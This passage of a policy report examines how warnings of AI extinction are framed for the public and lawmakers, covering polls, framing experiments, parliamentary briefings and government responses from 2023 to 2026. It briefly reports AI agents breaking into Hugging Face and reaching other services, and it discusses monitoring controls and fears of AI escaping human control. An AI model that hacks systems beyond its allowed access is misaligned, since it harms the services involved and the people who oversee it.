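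Their paper also shows that people can worry about a risk and still rank it below other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, the campaign group where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls around 60 percent said they were concerned about losing control of AI. A campaigner could have spent years trying to convince people who were already fairly worried, when the obstacle was that they worried more about other things. These figures predate the alarm of September 2026, so they are a poor guide to how high AI ranks now.

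Talking about jobs may also be a better way for the public to influence policymakers. *Is technology governance changing* (2024), a study of attention to AI policy, found that the public influenced policymakers' attention only when it discussed AI's economic side.

Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral. They take extinction seriously, and they want public anger about jobs and chatbots to lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that could later help with catastrophic risks. This is the tactical version of the present-harms framing, and their result supports it. They concede that such a campaign might achieve only age limits on chatbots. The message test measured only what people thought would move them to act, so it can't show which laws would follow.

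### Killer robots and a real break-in

Advocates of the governance framing expect talk of extinction to make people less willing to listen because it reminds them of films. Political scientists had already tested a similar idea with autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban called them "killer robots". Critics accused the campaigners of scaring the public, while some sympathisers feared that a comic-book name would make a serious issue look silly.

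Charli Carpenter, of the University of Massachusetts, tested the name in a survey of 1,000 Americans and reported the results on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. Half of the respondents read about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference to how many opposed them. It also made no difference whether Carpenter called the campaign the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". Both the critics and the worried sympathisers seem to have overestimated the name's effect on the public.

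In a 2018 paper, Kevin Young and Carpenter examined whether the films themselves mattered. As they explain in Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so they had the films in mind, and the other half answered afterwards. The reminder had no significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. It is hard to know whether the films caused that opposition, because people choose what they watch.

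Giving people different reasons did change opinion. Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter from another researcher, reports that public support rises when people hear that the weapons are necessary. Adding a military need changes the emphasis, whereas replacing "killer robots" with "autonomous weapons" only rewords the idea. If AI is similar, replacing "takeover" with "loss of control" will affect public opinion much less than adding or removing a reason to worry.

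However, these experiments measured opposition to a weapon, not respect for the person talking about it. A minister may agree with a campaigner about the weapons but not want to say "killer robots" in Parliament. The respondents also disliked the weapons already (nearly 40 percent strongly), and a name probably matters more to people who have no opinion yet.

Campaigners may also have meant the name mainly for a different audience, the media. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016) draws on in-depth interviews with leading campaigners and observation of campaign events. Carpenter's conversations with people in the movement suggested that attracting the media had always been the name's main purpose, and it does seem to have affected coverage. In a separate post, *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter observes that journalists and independent bloggers did most of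 the science-fiction framing. Jokes about films could also help specialists who disagreed strongly to keep talking. A speaker who avoids mentioning films therefore can't keep them out of the discussion, and may lose a useful way to ease tension.

More recent focus groups support openly acknowledging the resemblance. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, in July and August 2026, with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their moment-by-moment reactions to a script, which began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation.

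In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about. According to Engagious, this had a "sizable persuasive effect", and catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. In response, participants mentioned *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, but the script still persuaded them.

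It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the incident, because Engagious changed several parts of the script at once. These included the admission about science fiction and an argument that AI makes people dumber, which became an argument that AI is dehumanising. Engagious was also looking for a script that would win support for regulation, and its summary doesn't give scores or the number of participants. Still, the result is plausible, and it fits the idea that people had lacked a reference point. It also suggests that speakers who rely on famous names could instead describe something an AI system has done, which may persuade conservatives who distrust technology executives.

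In the first round, participants supported six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This is some of the best evidence for the robustness argument, because it suggests that a speaker doesn't have to persuade people of the extinction risk to gain their support for incident reports or government tests. Conservatives were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". But the script's proposals were fairly moderate. They included a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, which would be a much smaller demand on the public than an indefinite halt to development.

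### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

Experiments with real lawmakers are rare because lawmakers are busy and few, but American state legislatures together have more than 7,000 members. In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email over 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. Each email told a story about AI, offered expert information, or only described the think tank, and it presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical issue.

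Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the description of the think tank, expert information increased this engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, a gap too small to count as a real difference. These increases are relative, so if 50 offices in 1,000 had engaged anyway, a 34 percent increase would add 17. The ethical emails did as well as the competitive ones, and their article for general readers, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), reports that this was true regardless of party.

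These results are evidence against the assumption that legislators will engage only with dry, technical material about AI. They provide little evidence about how legislators respond to talk of extinction, because the stories concerned competition between the United States and China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Readers can easily picture both without accepting any claim about future machines. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few legislators had strong views about AI.

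Engagement also may not lead to support, because a legislator can click on a story out of curiosity and then oppose the bill. In research on childcare, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can reduce state legislators' support for the policy they are meant to promote. A vivid warning about AI could similarly get a campaigner a meeting but make the legislator less likely to vote for the bill, though nobody has tested this.

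The person delivering the message may matter as much as its content. *Limits of Lobbying*, which reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, found that a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff influenced legislators more than a passionate member of the public or a professional lobbyist. If the same applies to AI, a plain paragraph about loss of control from a parliamentary research service could influence lawmakers more than an excellent speech by a campaigner. Results from campaigners' briefings may then underestimate how persuasive a message about extinction can be.

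### One parliamentarian in three

ControlAI has the most direct experience of using the word "extinction" with lawmakers. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed over 70 British parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd or the Northern Ireland Assembly. One in three of those she met publicly backed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk and regulation.

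That disproves the prediction that no lawmaker would sign such a text, and shows that at least some will listen to a 45-minute discussion of the subject and then take a public position. García Martínez was right to count signatures instead of compliments, because parliamentarians are usually too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

But the one-in-three figure can't show whether mentioning extinction lost ControlAI any support, because there was no comparison group. Nobody gave similar parliamentarians the same briefing without extinction and asked them to sign a statement about regulation alone. If 60 percent of them would have signed that, mentioning extinction lost ControlAI nearly half its potential supporters. If 33 percent would have signed, it made no difference, and if 20 percent would have, it helped.

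The parliamentarians who agreed to meet were also not a random sample. García Martínez began by looking for people interested in AI, then wrote to others without an introduction. She followed up persistently and asked those she met to suggest colleagues. The people who said yes were probably more curious or more worried about AI than those who never replied. If, for example, ControlAI had written to 350 parliamentarians, met 70 and signed up 24, it would have signed up about a third of those it met but only 7 percent of those it approached. The difference matters because a lawmaker put off by the subject can ignore the invitation.

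The selection was less extreme than at Harvard, since García Martínez was not just collecting signatures from people who already followed the debate. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

Besides the warning, her briefings included the 2023 statement's list of signatories, the comparison with aircraft and medicines, and recent newspaper articles, which many lawmakers asked to keep. She also cited a YouGov poll, commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. Any of these, rather than the warning, might have persuaded someone to sign. A parliamentarian could also have signed mainly to support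 regulation and tolerated the sentence about extinction. Signing is a real public action, which most of the other studies lack, but it takes little effort and doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is or where AI ranks among their priorities.

Results from Britain may not carry over to the United States. The list of signatories impressed many British parliamentarians, but Engagious found that warnings from similar people left American conservatives unconvinced. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, but it does not say how many then supported its position, so its results there can't be compared with the British result.

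### Company directors, and a trial that would help

There is very little research on how company directors react. None of these experiments or briefings sampled them, and it would be risky to apply the public's answers to a board. A director may, for example, see a saving in the job losses that frighten employees. Directors also decide in private and have no voters to please, so they may be less afraid than a minister of looking foolish. But a board usually has a full agenda, and its lawyers can tell it that human extinction is not a business risk. There is no good evidence on which of these factors matters more.

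A randomised trial could answer most of the question for both audiences. It would start with a neutral invitation to a briefing on advanced AI, so that the subject of extinction did not affect who accepted. The organisers would then randomly assign those who accepted to one of three briefings:

1. A governance briefing on standards, testing, audits and liability, with no mention of extinction.
2. The same briefing with five minutes on loss of control and extinction, in the same sober tone.
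3. The same material as the second briefing, but opening with extinction and describing it as dramatically as a campaigner would.

All three briefings should be the same length, come from the same nonpartisan speakers and end with the same requests. The first two would differ only in whether they mentioned the worst case, which would test the effect of leaving it out. The second and third would differ in order and tone, which would test Amodei's complaint. Speakers could use the extra five minutes in the first briefing to discuss present harms, so that both versions in the first comparison are ones they might actually give.

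The organisers would have to measure all four results separately. Beforehand and again six months later, they could ask participants how likely they thought a loss of control was, and to list the most important issues they faced, without prompting them about AI. They could also ask about support for increasingly severe measures, from incident reports to a power to halt development. For action, they should rely on records instead of intentions: questions in Parliament, amendments and votes, or, for directors, whether the board ordered an outside test or set conditions for stopping a release. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023), an economics experiment on climate change, shows why this is worthwhile. In its sample of about 6,000 people, information about a new American climate law did not increase climate advocacy, but a short fictional story about campaigners increased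 donations to lobbying organisations by 19 percent.

A second, simpler test would include legislators who never come to a meeting. The organisers could send invitations that differed only in whether they mentioned extinction, much as Schiff and Schiff varied their emails, and count how many legislators accepted. This would test most directly whether mentioning extinction makes legislators less willing to hear a speaker.

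The trial would need more participants than any campaign has briefed so far. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two rates of support, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If one briefing persuaded 33 percent of lawmakers to sign a statement and another persuaded 23 percent, a trial would need about 312 people in each group to detect the difference. Together the groups would take up nearly all 650 members of the House of Commons. Detecting a difference of 20 points would take only about 66 in each group, but few people expect a few minutes of a briefing to matter that much. American state legislatures are therefore the obvious place to start. Colleagues talk to each other, so it would be safer to give everyone in a chamber the same briefing, although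 the trial would then need more people. For directors, the organisers could randomise whole sessions of training courses that many already attend.

The trial could support either camp. If the sober passage on extinction reduced support for audits and incident reports, advisers who want only those measures would have a good reason to leave it out. If the passage left that support unchanged but increased support for a power to halt development, those advisers would lose their main practical argument for omitting it. The passage might also make almost no difference to anything lawmakers did.

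## Wording or events: how governments' language on AI changed from 2023 to 2026

Nobody has run such a trial, but governments have changed how they talk about AI several times since 2023, and the timing of those changes gives some evidence about their causes. Changes in language and policy should have followed warnings if presentation caused them, or new capabilities and accidents if events did. Britain and the United States are the most useful cases because both turned away from talk of extreme risks and later had to deal with the subject again.

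### Bletchley and the complaint about science fiction

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Shortly beforehand, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that "science fiction is now science reality" and that the government could not dismiss the experts who warned of humans losing control (*Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall*). In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) listed risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely".

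In these speeches, two senior ministers repeated the warning about AI takeover, which is evidence against the view that officials stop listening when they hear it. All the countries present, including the United States and China, signed a statement on the risks. They also agreed to a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to test new models before release. But these were declarations and voluntary arrangements, and a government that takes a warning seriously enough to host a summit may still not legislate.

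It is also unclear how much of this the warnings achieved by themselves, because ministers had seen the technology as well as the open letters about it. ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, and Donelan supported her line about science fiction by pointing out that systems that could barely write a coherent sentence a few years before were now writing poetry and helping doctors detect cancer.

Ridicule did follow, some of it from Sunak's own side. A writer on ConservativeHome, a website for Conservative Party supporters, complained that the summit had dropped real-world concerns in favour of "sci-fi narratives about the impending AI apocalypse". The writer wanted to leave existential risk to philosophers and have policymakers discuss unemployment and inequality, but accepted that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, and so was rejecting only one extreme outcome.

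The article supports Amodei's view that alarming language attracts mockery. It is much weaker evidence that mockery changes policy, because safety was still a focus of international AI conferences in 2024, as Brookings notes.

### A new name for the same institute

Governments' tone changed in February 2025. Days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He also announced that the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak's government had founded, would become the AI Security Institute.

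Kyle's description of the institute's work was less of a change. According to *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, its scientists would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and how AI could undermine human control. He also called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", although the institute gained a team to study criminal misuse.

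The department explicitly ruled out bias and freedom of speech as topics for the institute, although bias is one of the present harms that critics of extinction talk care about most. Ministers' speeches did turn away from extreme risks in this period, as people often say, but the institute kept loss of control among its topics after its name changed. Advocates of the governance framing could fairly cite this as a case in which drier language protected work on an extreme outcome.

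But it did not produce a law. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. City AM reported that by September 2025 the government had not even published a consultation. Public opinion was not the obstacle, since 96 percent of British respondents in polling cited by City AM wanted audits of powerful systems. That December, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) urged the government to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. So a proposal for a ban was circulating in the governing party more than six months before the accident that gave it publicity, much as Kingdon's theory predicts.

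### A break-in, then a resignation

American politicians were already uneasy by the spring of 2026. The news site SecurityWeek reported that many members at the April roundtable described earlier worried about Anthropic's new Mythos model, which the company had restricted because of its hacking ability. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

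In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks he was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). If so, an administration hostile to regulation acted because of a new capability, before any major accident or famous resignation.

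That accident was the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents had reached four other services and Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own.

Officials responded fairly quickly. Within days, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House called in the leading companies in early August to clear up confusion about regulation. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Sanders's office gave the incidents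 as the reason.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic then set off a public panic. In a post that drew over 110 million views, he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him in a post. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

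Coxon's warning was not new. Axios points out that Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, and that Amodei had given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". According to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, Coxon later admitted that it was very hard to convey specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone, and that he needed to work on this. The warning spread anyway, perhaps because he had given up his job to make it or because recent break-ins made it easier to believe.

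### Belief or attention?

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, asking how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen percent called this "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also reports that 48 percent wanted to pause development because AI was "good enough", while 31 percent wanted it to continue.

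In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 percent said slowing down AI would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Most respondents to a CBS poll published on 18 September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In a Quinnipiac University poll at the end of the month, 71 percent preferred stricter guardrails and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

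In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53 percent of respondents already thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so the September warnings may not be what persuaded people.

The two polls on destruction used different words, so the change between them depends on which 2026 answers count as "likely", the word used in 2025. If only "almost certain" and "significant" count, belief fell from 53 percent to 37 percent. If "moderate" also counts, it rose from 53 percent to 63 percent. The second reading is generous, because a moderate risk could easily mean one in ten, which few people would call likely. The polls therefore don't show that belief increased.

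General opinion of AI also changed little. The share of respondents telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. That rise could be chance, because each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference between them about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)).

There is better evidence that salience increased. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Possible presidential candidates rushed to release plans for AI. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue's salience had grown since he took office in July. But these are signs of attention, and people can follow a story closely without ranking it above the cost of living. Repeating the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 ranking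 of AI against other problems would be a better test of salience.

In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. The poll also bears on Amodei's fear that sensational warnings would polarise the issue. In the middle of a very sensational month, 70 percent of those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. That gap is small by American standards, especially as Trump was calling the danger a hoax.

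### Monsters, bans and auditors

The official responses vary greatly in how far they oblige anyone to do anything.

| Kind | Response | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Vance's Frankenstein remark, September | None |
| Words | Burnham's speech, 30 November | None |
| Voluntary commitment | White House Accord, 29 September | None, though companies have since agreed dates |
| Bill | British bill on superintelligence | None unless Parliament passes it |
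| Bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None unless Congress passes it |
| Bill | AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act | None unless Congress passes them |
| Binding order | Renaming of AI, 29 September | Federal agencies must change their vocabulary |

Vice President J.D. Vance used the most dramatic language, complaining in mid-September that people at the frontier of AI were announcing they had built Frankenstein and then asking for "a one-world governance structure". He responded, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* quotes him at length. He also wanted AI companies to give other businesses the tools to defend themselves against new hacking models.

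Vance had used this sort of imagery before the September panic. On 2 September he spoke of "spiritual dark energy" around AI (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) dismissed his remark about Frankenstein as a half-sceptical act. Sincere or not, the remark shows that a listener can accept a frightening description of the problem and reject the remedy that usually comes with it. Amodei wanted governments to coordinate a slowdown, but Vance, hearing of the same danger, concluded that companies should restrain themselves.

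The bills to ban superintelligence come closest to what advocates of direct warning want. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked them to growing fears about AI systems escaping human control. The British bill would commit the government to seeking an international agreement to prevent superintelligence. *Time* reported that ControlAI wrote the British bill and advised on the American one.

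Sanders and Casar's bill would go further, banning superintelligence permanently and pausing advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve. But Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder proposals. One of these, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

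Opponents quickly targeted ControlAI's role. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) attacked the American bill largely by asking who had drafted it and who had paid the drafters, and by noting that ControlAI's funder Jaan Tallinn had also invested in Anthropic. This suggests that a campaign can get its wording into a bill and still give opponents an easy reason to ignore that wording.

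The governance framing did best at the White House. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
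2. An internal team that checks the controls.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Two weeks earlier, Trump had called AI takeover a hoax. His former AI adviser David Sacks, who attended the White House lunch where the parties agreed the Accord, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Trump accepted auditors without having to change his mind about extinction, as one would expect from the robustness argument.

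The accord's wording reflects the summer's incidents more than the September warnings. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the text, in which companies commit to ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing or had promised some of what they agreed to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting so much faith in self-policing when hacking incidents were likely to become more serious.

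The companies have since accepted some deadlines. On 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, but no regulator can fine a company for missing them.

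### "Super Intelligence" for everything

On the day he signed the Accord, Trump also issued the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A week earlier, he had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The order's full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, mentions the technology's promise and "limitless opportunities".

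The executive order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, at least until Congress or the president changes it. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. A program that recommends films would qualify. This is almost a pure case of Brugman's equivalence frame, because the new term refers to the same systems as the old one.

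In Trump's order the word serves to promote the technology, but Sanders uses practically the same word in his speeches as a reason to stop. He means a machine that outperforms people at most mental tasks or could plan humanity's destruction. Campaigners spent years teaching officials to associate "superintelligence" with losing control, but a government can quickly change how a word is used. Anyone who now briefs a federal agency on banning superintelligence will have to explain that this does not mean banning chatbots. Casar was already reassuring voters that nobody would take away their ChatGPT.

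The American counterpart of Britain's institute was also renamed and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The budgets are a better guide than the names to how much testing each government can do.

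### Burnham and the institute's letter

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the Manchester Compact, an agreement he hopes to reach during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

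Less than two years earlier, a minister from the same party had rejected the doomsayers. Burnham now warned of losing control, but in an administrative tone. He said that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, and the Downing Street text never mentions extinction. He seems to have settled on roughly the combination that García Martínez recommends to campaigners, although she would have included the word "extinction".

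Burnham's stated reasons were a letter from the AI Security Institute and a series of attacks. The institute believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It said self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham also said that a recent cyberattack on the government's work and pensions department appeared to have used AI, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

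The institute that wrote the letter exists because a government took the warnings of 2023 seriously, and it kept studying loss of control while ministers were mocking doomsayers. So although events seem to have mattered more than wording here, presentation may sometimes matter most through the organisations it helps create, which can recognise the significance of later events.

The speech created no legal duty for any developer. The latest Budget gave another £500 million to testing advanced AI, to cyber defences and to protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government also intends to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would mainly bind potential victims of an attack, such as hospitals and water companies, rather than AI developers.

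### Three causes at once

The message, the messenger and the incident could each have caused the changes of September 2026. To separate them, a researcher would want to see every combination. With three factors that can each be present or absent, that makes eight. History has provided only about three:

- **2023.** There was a stark message from famous scientists and executives, but no incident comparable to the break-in. Governments made declarations and founded institutes.
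- **August 2026.** There was an incident, but no new warning that caught the public's attention. Legislators introduced a bill and the White House held a meeting, while most participants in the August focus groups had never heard of the break-in.
- **September 2026.** There was an incident, a stark message, and an insider who had given up his job to deliver it. The public panicked and Trump signed the Accord.

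Comparing August with September suggests that the break-in alone moved some legislators but didn't alarm the public. That comparison can't show whether Coxon's words or his resignation made the difference, because they came at the same time. Comparing 2023 with September 2026 suggests that the incident mattered, but in those three years AI had become far more capable and both countries had changed governments. The American midterm elections were also approaching, and voters were already angry about jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

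Advocates of direct warning can reasonably say that talk of extinction did not make officials unwilling to listen. A vice president engaged with the warnings, two legislatures received bills to prevent extinction, and the White House invited the companies' leaders while the warnings dominated the news. But advocates can't say that this talk has produced a binding limit on AI development. The binding rules discussed earlier, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, both predate the break-in, and their supporters argued for them mainly in terms of transparency and product safety.

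The Accord is the best example for those who prefer the governance framing, since it consists entirely of controls, audits and board committees. It is unclear whether Trump would have signed it in a calmer month. Britain had many calmer months between early 2025 and the summer of 2026, but its government did not produce the AI bill it had promised.

Opposition to data centres and fear of job losses did much to make AI a political problem for Trump, yet the four layers of the Accord that the alarm produced deal with neither. This is some of the better evidence that extinction scenarios are a distraction, though an administration that favours rapid development might have ignored both concerns anyway.

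The Accord's deadlines will provide a modest test of whether routine commitments can outlast the alarm that produced them. They can if the companies appoint credible auditors and give them real access after the public has moved on to other news. If the companies miss the deadlines, that will suggest they made progress mainly because of the alarm.

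## Do risk registers, legal thresholds and company filings lose the extreme outcomes?

The auditors and board committees that the White House Accord calls for will have to record AI's dangers, and organisations already have tools for recording risks such as fires, fraud and power cuts. An adviser who leaves "extinction" out of a briefing is relying on those tools to include that outcome. Advocates of direct warning expect the tools to omit it. They are largely right about how the tools work, although officials and companies have recently included extreme outcomes in some formal documents.

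### A scale that ends at five

Many organisations rank risks on a grid, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) scores each risk from 1 to 5 on both, and includes the scales it uses. The impact score draws on several measures, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to services.

| Score | Deaths | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
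| 1 | 1–8 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 9–40 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 41–200 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 201–1,000 | 5–25% |
| 5 | More than 1,000 | Above 25% |

Each step up either scale multiplies the figure by about five, but the top band for deaths has no upper limit. Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people by January 2023, according to a speech in the House of Lords (2023). It gets the same score as an accident that kills 1,001. If the scale continued, with each band five times the last, Covid-19 would score 8, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11, and the death of everyone on Earth would score 14.

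The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit either, so chances of one in 600 and one in a billion both score 1. This should bother sceptics, who can't use the grid to show that they consider AI takeover far less likely than a nuclear accident.

A mathematical analysis by Cox (2008), *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Matrices do worst when frequent events are mild and severe events are rare. They can then be "worse than useless", because a manager would do better to choose at random. AI risks probably follow this pattern, with many small failures and a few possible disasters.

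The register has a good defence because officials designed it for emergency planning. They use it to decide what the country needs for the consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or a loss of electricity. A scenario in which everyone dies doesn't help a planner decide how many generators to buy. This defence covers using the grid to plan responses to disasters, but a government or company that uses the same grid to decide which disasters to prevent will give too little weight to the largest ones.

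### The worst case that seems reasonable

Before officials score a risk, they choose a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it, meaning the worst plausible version once they have discounted highly unlikely variations. This excludes the most extreme versions before anyone estimates how likely they are.

The Cabinet Office unit that ran the assessment had a sensible reason for this rule. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), it wanted to avoid comparing the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. Each scenario had to be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. A department submitting a superintelligence scenario would have no precedent to cite and very little data.

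What counts as a reasonable worst case can also depend on what the government can prepare for. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told a House of Lords committee that officials had based the worst case for influenza on what was challenging yet reasonable to plan for, rather than solely on how bad a pandemic could be. If so, a shortage of resources could lead officials to understate the danger.

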